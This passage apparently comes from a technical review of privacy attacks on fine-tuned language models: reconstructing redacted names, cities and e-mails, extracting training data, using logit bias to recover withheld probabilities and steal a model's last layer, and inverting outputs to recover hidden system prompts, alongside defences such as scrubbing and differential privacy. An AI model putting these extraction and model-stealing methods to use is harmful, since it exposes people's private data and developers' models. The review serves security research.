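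Part of COVA's advantage may come from its larger pool. The beam search kept 100 unfinished strings, while COVA kept at least 300 whenever it had to cut the pool. On the legal data, given only the name, beam search found the right city in 6.70% of cases within both its first 25 and its first 50 answers, which suggests that it had run out of valid cities. A wider beam might have closed some of the gap, but it would have needed more compute.

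### Discounting answers that suit anyone

A search by logprob puts common answers near the top whoever the person is. COVA therefore scores its leading candidates a second time, after a generic prompt such as "The date of birth is", and subtracts. With Pₜ for the prompt about the person and P₉ for the generic one, the new score of a candidate c is

s(c) = log p(c | Pₜ) − log p(c | P₉)

Suppose Houston has a logprob of −3.0 after the prompt about John Doe and −3.2 after the generic prompt, and Gainesville has −5.0 and −8.0. Houston is more likely after both prompts, but John Doe's name makes it only 1.2 times as likely as it was after the generic prompt. The name makes Gainesville 20 times as likely, so Gainesville moves to the top of the ranking.

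COVA re-ranks only the first 10 cities or the first 20 dates. This excludes very unlikely candidates that could rank first under a plain difference, but it also means re-ranking can't affect whether the right answer is among the first 25 or 50. COVA doesn't re-rank e-mail addresses, because they depend strongly on the person's name. Every improvement in the table above therefore comes from the search. Re-ranking can affect only the results for the first five cities or dates, and the paper doesn't separate its effect there from that of the search.

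The generic prompt and the public base model correct for different effects. If most patients in the private data live in Gainesville, fine-tuning makes Gainesville more likely for every patient, and a comparison with the base model would raise Gainesville's score each time. The generic prompt largely removes this effect because the same fine-tuned model produces both scores. But if the base model already linked a surname with a certain region, the generic prompt would leave that link in the score, while a comparison with the base model would help remove it.

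### How much comes from fine-tuning

The base model shows how many of the right answers were lucky or easy guesses. For cities in the medical data, with 50 answers per attempt and results averaged over the invented people, Furukawa and Oprea found the following:

| What the attacker has besides the name | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted conversation | 8.03% | 22.63% | 14.60 |
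| Format of the training data | 7.58% | 22.30% | 14.72 |
| Summary of symptoms | 12.06% | 20.00% | 7.93 |
| Keywords | 12.22% | 19.79% | 7.57 |
| Demographic details | 12.39% | 20.85% | 8.45 |
| Nothing | 11.08% | 15.74% | 4.66 |

A generic complaint in the right format worked as well as the person's own conversation. For e-mail addresses, all the settings gave about 21% except the name alone, which gave 15.85%. In these two cases, a prompt that resembled the training data mattered more than facts about the person. An attacker might learn that format by using the service normally.

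Given a summary of the legal dispute, COVA had the right city among 50 answers 35.94% of the time, but fine-tuning accounted for only 4.39 points of that, which is why the comparison with the base model matters. The legal clients were concentrated in fewer cities, so their cities were easier to guess. Furukawa and Oprea had already excluded New York and Los Angeles because the base model suggested them for almost everyone.

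Dates of birth were very hard to recover. Given the person's age and other demographic details, COVA included the right date among its 50 answers only 1.46% of the time. An attacker who knew the age and when the person stated it could pick 50 of the 365 possible dates at random and be right about 14% of the time. The base model never found the date in this setting, so the 1.46% still suggests some memorisation, but the attack would be of little practical use.

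Leakage grew with model size in the one family that Furukawa and Oprea tested at three sizes. When the models received a summary of the symptoms, fine-tuning raised the share of e-mail addresses among the first five answers by 13.84 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by 4.78 points for the 7-billion-parameter version, but lowered it by 0.61 points for the 3-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-LLM 7B leaked far fewer addresses than Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, so size alone doesn't predict the risk.

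Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a success rate of up to 48.9% for untargeted extraction with such a method. Furukawa and Oprea placed eight public pairs of names and details before the question about each invented patient. When COVA had only the patient's name, its rate for cities fell from 15.74% to 4.96%, although on the legal data it rose from 35.95% to 41.92%. Public examples may help extract public facts from a model, but they contain nothing about associations that exist only in private conversations.

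### What each attack requires

Both new attacks improve coverage more than ranking. Recollect and Rank does this by giving the target more context before it generates an answer, while COVA keeps the context fixed and explores more of the possible answers. An attacker could in principle combine them by running COVA's search at the gap in a partly rewritten text.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Ranking | Access to the target | Public model |
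|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | Samples after the prefix | Perplexity of the whole text | Probability access | RoBERTa fills the other gaps |
| Meng and colleagues | Rewritten copies of the redacted text | Partial loss, calibrated with the base model | Generated text and probability access | The target's base model calibrates the scores |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Search through likely continuations | Logprob, then the difference from a generic prompt | Probability access, or top-k access without re-ranking | None |

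Recollect and Rank assumes that the attacker knows which public model the developer started from and can run it. Meng and colleagues argue that open-source licences often require developers to disclose this base model, but concede that the assumption may fail for proprietary models. The attack would work almost as well without the base model. Ranking by the target's partial loss alone gave 22.1% instead of 22.3%, and Meng and colleagues used this ranking for Phi-3.5 Mini.

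Losing the ability to score a chosen text would be more serious. The attacker could still collect names from the rewritten copies, but would have to pick one by another rule, such as how often each name appears. This might work for a strongly memorised name, but it could also select a name just because it is common, as an uncalibrated ranking does.

COVA is the only one of the three attacks that these papers report testing on a closed commercial model. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's interface, which returned logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens and could not score a chosen answer after a second prompt. They therefore limited the search to those 20 tokens and left out the re-ranking. With only the patient's name, fine-tuning raised the share of e-mail addresses found among the first 50 answers from 5.45% to 13.18%, and the share of cities from 2.91%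 to 8.09%. The 20-token limit probably matters more for cities, since the full version of COVA considers up to 50 tokens at the start of a city but no more than 20 at any point in an e-mail address. The version tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash would not work on the newer Gemini models that, according to users, no longer return logprobs.

### A public model that chooses the prompts

Furukawa and Oprea's table of earlier work lists one attack that needs a public surrogate, a model that stands in for the target while the attacker prepares. *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses the surrogate to choose prompts that make the target generate as much personal data as possible. This is an extraction attack rather than a reconstruction attack, and the surrogate doesn't fill gaps as RoBERTa does or calibrate scores as the base model does in Recollect and Rank.

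The surrogate in the experiments is GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model with 125 million parameters and known training data. The attacker uses each token in its vocabulary as a one-token prompt, generates 200 texts from each, and counts the pieces of personal data that also occur in the training data. From the 1% of prompts with the highest counts, the attacker selects 20 that put the surrogate into very different internal states, hoping they will draw out different parts of the target's training data. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 256 tokens per text, the first round generates about 2.6 billion tokens. The attacker can do this on a private computer without querying the target.

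The target then generates 2,000 texts in each of 100 rounds. In round N, the attacker picks the prompt x with the highest score

S(x) = √(ln N / nₓ) − c × perplexity(x)

where nₓ is the number of earlier rounds with that prompt, c is a weight, and the perplexity is the average for the personal data it has produced so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The first term favours prompts that the attacker has rarely used. In round 20 it is 1.73 for a prompt used once and 0.77 for one used five times. The second term favours prompts whose results the target finds likely, because these may be memorised.

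In 17 of 24 comparisons, covering four models, two e-mail collections and three types of data, the method extracted more than any baseline. From GPT-Neo fine-tuned on Enron it extracted 2,513 e-mail addresses, about 1.5% more than the best existing result of 2,477, which came from an older baseline that starts without any text. Keum and colleagues obtained 1,393 with the 2023 extraction attack of Lukas and colleagues, which also starts from an empty prompt. Most of the gap between the method and the 2023 attack must therefore have a cause other than the optimised prompts, such as the way the texts were sampled.

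## Redacted training data and differential privacy as defences

A developer can defend against these attacks before or during fine-tuning. Scrubbing removes personal data from the text before the model is trained on it. Differentially private training leaves the text unchanged but limits how much the model can learn from any one record. Lukas and colleagues tested both defences on GPT-2, separately and together.

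### How scrubbing works and what it misses

A scrubbing program runs an entity tagger over each sentence of the training set and replaces every tagged item with a mask. Lukas and colleagues combined two taggers, Flair and Presidio, to cover 21 types of item. According to *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), typical pipelines also include fixed patterns and task-specific rules.

The scrubber in the GPT-2 experiments replaced every item it removed with the same mask. Other scrubbers write the type of the item, such as NAME, or give each person one pseudonym throughout. Pseudonyms keep the text more useful, but they also let an attacker collect all the sentences about one person, so recovering the name once identifies that person in all of them.

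Taggers make mistakes. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical text in which a tagger found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. They add that no publicly available tagger marks descriptions of a person's appearance, which can also identify someone. Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio on their synthetic medical conversations. For each type of personal data in the table, precision is the share of masked items that were really of that type, and recall is the share of true items that Presidio masked under any label.

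| Type of item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Person's name | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Location | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Date or time | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The published figures for the legal conversations are the same except for a 0.01 difference in one value, which is surprising for two separate datasets.

Presidio left 38% of the locations in the text. If it missed each mention independently, a person's city that was mentioned three times would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.62³) of being left in at least once. Dates had the opposite problem, as about seven in eight of the items that Presidio masked as dates were something else, such as medication quantities or ZIP codes.

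Masking too much makes the model less useful. Fine-tuning on scrubbed medical conversations raised perplexity only from 2.37 to 2.47. But some tasks, such as editing an e-mail containing the user's name, required the model to use details from the prompt. In these tasks, the model trained on scrubbed text wrote placeholders in 35.7% of its medical replies and 15.2% of its legal ones, while the model trained on the original text never did.

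Scrubbing also leaves private facts that don't identify anyone by themselves. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), the names of invented medications stayed in the text, and scrubbing alone ranked below most other methods on privacy. In one comparison it ranked below fine-tuning on the original text, although this was not consistent. One suggested explanation is that identical placeholders make the text less varied, so the model learns the rest more easily.

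### Private training, step by step

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. For each text, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. A text with an unusual name can have a very large gradient and leave a strong trace in the model. Differentially private training limits that trace as follows:

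1. It computes a separate gradient for each record in a batch.
2. It shrinks, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the weights.
4. It keeps account of how much all the updates together could reveal, and expresses the total as epsilon.

In a model with two weights and a gradient length limit of 1, two records might have gradients of (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first has a length of 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has a length of 0.5 and stays as it is. The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.4). Without clipping, the sum would be (3.3, 3.6), nearly all of it from the first record. After clipping, removing either record changes the sum by at most 1 in length. Adding random noise, such as (−0.5, 0.7), turns the sum into (0.4, 1.1)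 and makes it hard to tell whether a particular record contributed.

Lukas and colleagues used a limit of 1, batches of 64 records and four passes through 118,161 court records, or about 7,400 updates. Each update can reveal a little more about the records, so longer training needs more noise to stay within the same epsilon. They set epsilon to 8, similar to the values they cite for systems in use at Apple and Google.

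### What epsilon promises

Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure. O is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete "John Doe lives in" with his real address. Differential privacy guarantees that

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

In these experiments, the small allowance δ was one divided by the number of records. If we ignore δ, a single record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when epsilon is 1, and about 2,981 times as likely when epsilon is 8. With an epsilon of 8, a result with a probability of 1 in 100,000 without John Doe's record could have a probability of 3% with it.

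The guarantee also limits membership tests. Suppose a test correctly clears 99% of non-members. At an epsilon of 8, the inequality requires it to also clear at least 0.99/2,981 of the members, or 0.03%, so it could still detect up to 99.97% of them. At an epsilon of 1, the guarantee would cap detection at 2.7%. Any strong protection that experiments find at an epsilon of 8 therefore mostly reflects the attacks tried so far, and a better attack could do more damage without violating the guarantee.

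The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a fact appears in k records, the ε for removing all of them is k times as large. With an ε of 1 and five records, the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 148, and δ grows too. Lukas and colleagues give the example of "Jane Doe was diagnosed with cancer" circulating within a small group. Private training can hide who wrote each message and still let the model learn the diagnosis. A developer could try to protect whole groups of records, but usually doesn't know which records belong together, and protecting large groups requires much more noise.

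This happens easily in their court data because they split each case into numbered facts and treated every fact as a separate record. An applicant named in several facts of one case is therefore in several records. On average, a name occurred 4.66 times in the court data and 11.68 times in the Enron e-mails.

### GPT-2 Large with each defence

These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases, with an epsilon of 8 for private training:

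| Measure | No defence | Private training | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference among 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Extraction recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Membership AUC | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Test perplexity | 14 / 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

For extraction, recall is the share of names in the training data that the model generates, and precision is the share of generated names that come from the training data.

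Private training reduced reconstruction the most, from 18.27% to 0.55%, but a list of candidate names, such as a staff directory, can undo much of that protection. With a list, the attack still picked the right name from 100 candidates 8.32% of the time and from 500 candidates 3.71% of the time, the latter about 18 times the rate of random guessing. The privately trained model seldom generates the right name, but it still tends to score that name above the others. Having a list made the attack about 15 times as successful against this model, compared with four times against the undefended one.

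Scrubbing reduced inference to chance but left the membership AUC at 0.82, because the model can still memorise the rest of each sentence. If a hospital scrubbed its letters before training on them, an outsider might still be able to test whether a particular letter was included. That alone could reveal that someone was a patient. The membership test in this experiment used reference models trained on similar texts, and private training reduced it to chance.

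Private training did less well on the Yelp reviews, where it only roughly halved GPT-2 Large's extraction recall, from 13.63% to 6.51%. Some of the remaining matches may be coincidences, since most names in these reviews are first names. Unlike the undefended models, the privately trained models never produced a name that occurred only once in the training data, which is consistent with differential privacy's guarantee for single records. Models trained privately on the Enron e-mails leaked no real phone numbers, but they leaked e-mail addresses, which often resemble their owners' names.

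The undefended model has a perplexity of 9, or 14 when the personal data it generates is masked. The privately trained model also has a perplexity of 14. It can still generate names, so it is best compared with the unmasked 9, an increase of five points. The scrubbed model, with a perplexity of 16, has learned to generate masks instead of names, so it is best compared with the masked 14. Most of scrubbing's total increase of seven points seems to come from the missing names, and only about two points from poorer predictions otherwise. Adding private training to scrubbing did not raise the rounded perplexity further.

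### When the same tagger hides and counts the names

The zeros for scrubbing may understate leakage, because Lukas and colleagues used the same tagger to scrub the data and to measure the leaks. If the tagger misses a name, the name stays in the training text, and the tagger may miss it again if the model generates it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

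A rough calculation shows how much leakage the measurement could miss. The cited recall rates are 84% to 93% for a tagger trained on hand-annotated text and 77% for one without that training, so the better tagger would miss between 7% and 16% of names. If those names leaked at the same rate as names from the undefended model, extraction would recover between 1.6% and 3.7% of all names, or 5.3% with the weaker tagger. Extraction recovered about 3% after private training, so scrubbing alone may be no better against extraction. The estimate could be too high, because a tagger that misses a name once may remove it elsewhere, leaving the model fewer copies to learn from.

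The same weakness affects the figures for the other models, but only in the counting. It is most serious for scrubbing, because a name that scrubbing misses stays in the training data and is likely to be missed in the count too.

### Fewer leaks that are just as accurate

An average success rate can also hide a few leaks that an attacker could be confident are real. Lukas and colleagues did not test attacks designed to find such cases. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on the same collection of court cases, had them write freely, and counted how often names, locations and mentions of race or nationality from the training data appeared in the output.

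| Model | Epsilon | Perplexity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No private training | 9.14 | 40.02% | 10.92% |
| GPT-2 Large | 8 | 12.00 | 42.05% | 5.38% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 14.97 | 15.32% | 1.97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No private training | 8.13 | 60.12% | 2.86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 15.66 | 9.76% | 0.53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 42.01 | 1.16% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | No private training | 13.48 | 45.01% | 4.26% |
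| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 20.63 | 15.69% | 0.57% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 24.84 | 8.78% | 0.39% |

At an epsilon of 8, GPT-2 Large leaked half as many items as before, but each generated item was just as likely to be real. About 42 of every 100 items an attacker collected would come from the training data. In the newer models, precision also fell sharply, but perplexity rose more than in GPT-2 Large. At an epsilon of 1, Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity was five times as high as without private training.

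The 42% is hard to reconcile with the 3% precision that Lukas and colleagues found for the same model and epsilon. The gap may be partly because the 3% is for people's names, whereas Hughes and colleagues averaged over types that include nationalities, which are easier to guess. The two groups also used different software for private training, and their undefended models leaked at different rates. Epsilon alone evidently doesn't determine how much an attacker can extract.

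Hughes and colleagues also tried to reduce leaks by finding and weakening the internal connections that a model relies on to predict personal data. When they did this to the privately trained GPT-2 Large, recall fell to around 1% but precision rose to around 80%. They warn that such a model rarely leaks personal data, but an attacker can trust most of what it does leak.

### Names that occur many times

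Lukas and colleagues found that a name occurring twice as often in the training data was generated about twice as often. On that basis, removing nine of ten copies would reduce a name's leakage by 90%. Differentially private training had a similar effect, making names roughly ten times less extractable. Lukas and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that, in models trained from scratch, leakage of whole sequences grew faster than the number of copies.

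This supports deduplication, the removal of repeated records before training. Deduplication also makes the privacy guarantee more useful, because a fact that appears in only one record gets the full protection. Lukas and colleagues mention deduplication as a possible data preparation step but don't test it, so their evidence for it is indirect.

The effect of repetition is less clear in newer models. Furukawa and Oprea saw no consistent effect in their synthetic conversations, where each item had fewer than ten copies. They looked for a particular person's details, while the earlier count included any name the model wrote. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German hospital discharge summaries. A name's frequency in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how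 often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times as high.

Removing exact copies of a record also leaves many repeated names in place. John Doe's name may appear in twenty different e-mails, none of which is a duplicate. A search for identical records misses forwarded Enron e-mails too, because the earlier message sits inside a longer one. Lukas and colleagues propose scrubbing the names that private training protects poorly, such as those that occur often, and leaving the others in the text so that the model stays more useful.

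### Private training and its alternatives on hospital records

The discharge summaries are a harder test of private training because the names were only in the model's input. Szep and colleagues trained the model to write follow-up plans, a task that did not require the names. To test for leaks, they prompted the model with the 50 tokens before a name and recorded its output. One measure counted every generated name that appeared anywhere in the dataset, even if it belonged to the wrong patient. Private training reduced this count by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method they tried.

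But this measure includes many coincidences. The public Llama model, which had not been fine-tuned on the summaries, produced 1,940 matches. After ordinary fine-tuning it produced 1,604, although the number of different names rose from 719 to 1,334. Some of the reduction from private training may therefore come from the model writing fewer common names. Szep and colleagues also noticed that the privately trained models sometimes repeated themselves and that results varied widely between training runs.

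Two methods applied after fine-tuning were more reliable when the attacker drew 32 continuations for each name. One trains the model to lower the probability of selected names, and the other trains it to prefer masked text to the original. Both depend on a good set of example names, whereas private training doesn't require identifying the sensitive parts of a text. But private training can't repair a finished model because it has to be applied during training, which *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) lists as a drawback.

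Even after private training, a model can retain personal data that ordinary prompts do not extract. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-Neo after private fine-tuning on the Enron e-mails. The prompt-selection method of Keum and colleagues extracted 4,154 names on its own and 7,539 when combined with changes to the model's internal activations. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make these changes, which are not possible for an outsider who can only send queries.

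### Training on the originals and publishing a redacted copy

In Recollect and Rank, as in the 2023 reconstruction attack, the developer fine-tunes the model on the complete texts, and only the attacker's copy has the names removed. The paper therefore doesn't prove that training on redacted text fails, though readers could easily think it does, because Meng and colleagues warn in their abstract that models leak personal data "even when training data has been scrubbed".

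The danger comes from publishing the redacted copy alongside a model trained on the unredacted text. Better redaction of the copy would not remove the names from that model. A developer who wants to release both can train the model on the redacted copy instead, as Lukas and colleagues did in their scrubbing test. A name the tagger missed would still be in the model, but it would also be visible in the published copy, so nobody would need the model to reconstruct it.

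Keeping the redacted copy private gives only limited protection. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, COVA found patients' e-mail addresses about four-fifths as often when given only the patient's name as when given the redacted conversation. They also fine-tuned models on scrubbed conversations. They report how useful those models were and how accurately Presidio had masked the data, but not how many details their attack could still recover.

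## Recovering withheld probabilities through logit bias

A developer can also defend a finished model by limiting what its interface returns. The reconstruction attacks use the target model's probabilities to score names, so an interface that returns probabilities for only the five or twenty most likely tokens hides the scores of almost all names. Until 2024, however, some of the largest providers with this limit also offered a setting called logit bias, which let outsiders work out the missing scores.

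### Raising a token's score until it wins

Logit bias adds a user-chosen number to a token's logit before the softmax. According to OpenAI's help page, values range from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which makes the model choose only that token. In one example on the page, the user bans the word "time" after "Once upon a", and the model continues with the opening of Poe's "The Raven".

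In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use logit bias to measure probabilities. They set the temperature to zero so that the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. They then double the bias on another token until that token becomes the output, and find the smallest sufficient bias by bisection.

Let z be a token's logit and N the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Without any bias, the logprobs of the top token and of token i are

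log p(top) = z(top) − log N

log p(i) = z(i) − log N

Token i draws level with the top token at the bias β for which z(i) + β = z(top). Subtracting the first line from the second gives

log p(i) = log p(top) − β

Suppose the target gives London a probability of 0.5 after "John Doe lives in", which is a logprob of −0.69, and Liverpool overtakes it when given a logit bias of 2.30. Liverpool's logprob without the bias is then −0.69 − 2.30 = −2.99, a probability of 0.05. Adding the bias instead of subtracting it would give 1.61, or a probability of 5, which is impossible.

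Morris and colleagues' algorithm correctly returns minus the bias. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) also subtracts the bias, and the bisection in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same search but adds β to the top token's logprob, which is probably a slip.

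The formula requires the top token's logprob. If the interface hides that too, the outsider can search the whole vocabulary and scale the results so the probabilities add up to 1. Without that logprob, searching only a short list of candidates gives just the ratios between their probabilities.

### What a short list saves

If no token needs a bias above 100, twelve halvings narrow the interval to 100/4,096, or 0.024. The midpoint is off by at most 0.012, which changes the estimated probability by about 1%. At twelve queries per token, the total number of queries grows in proportion to the number of candidate tokens, so a smaller candidate set requires fewer queries. This calculation is an illustration, not a reported attack.

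| Tokens to search | Queries |
|---|---|
| GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 | About 603,000 |
| 4,096 tokens | About 49,000 |
| A list of 64 | 768 |

Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the search takes 800,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at a precision of one millionth. That is eight steps per token, which matches a base-10 logarithm. But halving an interval of 100 until it is smaller than a millionth takes 27 steps, so the search would need about 2.7 million queries.

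These query counts are for one position after one prompt. To also use the text after a gap, the outsider has to measure every suffix token again for each name. With 64 one-token names and a ten-token suffix, that takes 64 × 11 × 12 = 8,448 queries. The interface must also let the outsider fix all the text before each position.

If the interface returns the top token's logprob, the outsider can add up the 64 probabilities and learn the list's coverage.

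### Reading several tokens per query

The search is much faster when the returned logprobs reflect the bias. Carlini and colleagues add the same large bias B to four tokens at once, so that an interface with five logprobs returns those four and the ordinary top token. The bias changes the normalisation, but it does so equally for all five. If y stands for a returned logprob,

z(i) − z(top) = y(i) − y(top) − B

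With B = 20, Liverpool would come back with a logprob near 0 and London with one near −17.7. The difference of 17.7, minus 20, is −2.3, as before. (Carlini and colleagues write the formula for the opposite difference, z(top) − z(i), and print −B where the algebra gives +B. With the printed sign, the result would be −37.7 instead of 2.3.)

A list of 64 names takes 16 such queries, plus one for the top token's ordinary logprob. Finlayson and colleagues independently developed the same method. They also tried using all five places for new tokens, but the biased tokens then hold almost all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, which is lost to rounding.

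OpenAI's interface also gave slightly different answers to identical queries, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their logprobs to identify which version had produced each response. They estimate that recovering a full distribution takes 133,000 calls with four versions, instead of 25,000.

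An interface that returns only one logprob can still reveal the others. Lowering a token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change depends on the lowered token's probability p:

p = [exp(y − y′) − 1] / (1/e − 1)

Here y and y′ are the top token's logprobs before and after the change. If Liverpool has a probability of 0.05, lowering its logit raises London's probability from 0.5 to about 0.516. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the rise is so small that rounding can easily hide it.

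Bisection still works when the API returns no logprobs, and the outsider can speed it up by biasing many tokens in the same query. If the output is token k, then z(k) + b(k) ≥ z(j) + b(j) for every other token j, where z is a token's logit and b is its bias. Each output therefore gives many inequalities at once. OpenAI allowed biases on up to 300 tokens per query.

Carlini and colleagues compared these methods:

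| Interface returns | Method | Precision in bits | Queries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare four tokens with the top one | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Solve for five tokens at once | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Lower one token's score by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Output token only | Bisection, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Output token only | Bisection on many tokens together | 18.0 | 3.7 |

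Without logprobs, each query returns one of 300 possible tokens, which carries at most about 8.2 bits. Recovering a logit to 18 bits of precision therefore takes at least three queries per token if the logits are spread evenly over the allowed range, so a method that needs 3.7 queries per token is already close to the limit.

### Why some tokens determine the rest

The last step of a typical language model computes the logits by multiplying the hidden state, a list of numbers, by a fixed table of weights with one row per vocabulary entry. The length of this list, called the hidden width, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 entries. The logits can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

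A model with four tokens, A to D, and a hidden width of two might have output weight rows of (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden state of (3, 1) then gives logits of 3, 1, 4 and 5. For any hidden state, C's logit is A's plus B's, and D's is twice A's minus B's, so the logits of A and B determine the other two.

An outsider can work out unmeasured logits from measured ones without knowing the model's weights. Suppose a model with a hidden width of 2 gave tokens A, B, C and D the logits (3, 1, 4, 5) on one prompt and (1, 2, 3, 0) on another. On a new prompt, the outsider measures only A and B and gets 4 and 3. These are the sums of the earlier values for A and B, so C must be 4 + 3 = 7 and D must be 5 + 0 = 5. Since logprobs give the logits only up to a shared constant, the outsider needs one more token than the hidden width. The top token can be the extra one, so for a model with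 a width of 4,096, the outsider uses bisection on 4,096 other tokens, which takes the 49,000 queries in the table above.

To recover full distributions in fewer calls, an outsider first has to collect as many of them as the model's hidden width. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues' numerically stable method takes 25,000 calls per distribution, or about 100 million calls in total, at an estimated $512. Each further distribution then takes about 1,000 calls. The initial collection is worthwhile for someone who wants full distributions for thousands of prompts, but not for someone with a list of 64 names and one redacted sentence.

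### Measuring commercial models

The same structure also reveals the model's hidden width. Carlini and colleagues collected full distributions and used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to count the independent directions in which they vary. For Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped growing at about 2,048, the true width. For the small GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model hardly uses the other 11 directions.

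With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish two.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
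| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of ada and babbage almost exactly, except for an unknown transformation of the hidden state. An outsider can't completely remove this ambiguity, because a model with transformed hidden states and matching weights would produce the same outputs. They see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, where the calculations are no longer linear.

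Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 distributions from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They infer that the true width is 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the count. Their guess is plausible, but they measured only the higher figure.

Some developers build the target model by adding a private last layer to a public encoder, which turns text into hidden states. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on such models by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. The attacker can run the encoder locally to compute the hidden states, so each returned logit gives an equation for the private weights. In the example above, token C's logit is 4 for the hidden state (3, 1) and 3 for (1, 2). Its weights (a, b) therefore satisfy 3a + b = 4 and a + 2b = 3, so they are (1, 1). If the hidden states were unknown,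 the weights would remain ambiguous.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

A next-token distribution also contains information about the text before it. Companies often put hidden instructions in front of a user's message, and Morris and colleagues wanted to recover them. They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Even far from the changed word, the next-token probabilities differed slightly, mostly for unlikely tokens.

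They then trained T5, a public model with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct the prompt from the full next-token distribution. The training data were about two million instructions and the distributions they produced in Llama 2 7B. T5 exactly recovered 26.6% of new instructions from the same collection, and 23.4% when the distributions came from the chat version of Llama 2.

Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the distributions at many steps of the model's reply, since some parts of a prompt affect the output only later. To keep the input small, they used the logprobs of only about as many tokens as the model's hidden state has dimensions. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The code prompts and the conversations about helpful and harmful requests come from outside the training collection.

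| Method | Similar instructions | Code prompts | Helpful and harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, one distribution | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| An earlier method that uses only generated text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 distributions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Nazir and colleagues stress that their method needs fewer logprobs per step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it would need about 4,600 instead of 100,277, so an outsider could run 21 steps with fewer logprobs than one full distribution requires. But their best results used 64 steps. For Llama 2, whose vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, 64 steps with 4,196 tokens each require about 269,000 logprobs, about eight times as many as one full distribution. At 3.7 queries per logprob, recovering these for a single prompt through an interface without logprobs would take about a million queries. The experiments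 didn't need these queries because the researchers ran the models themselves.

Names are hard to recover this way. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the output keeps the structure of a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but changes the book to Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The target model's probabilities did not favour either title.

### Patterns across many prompts

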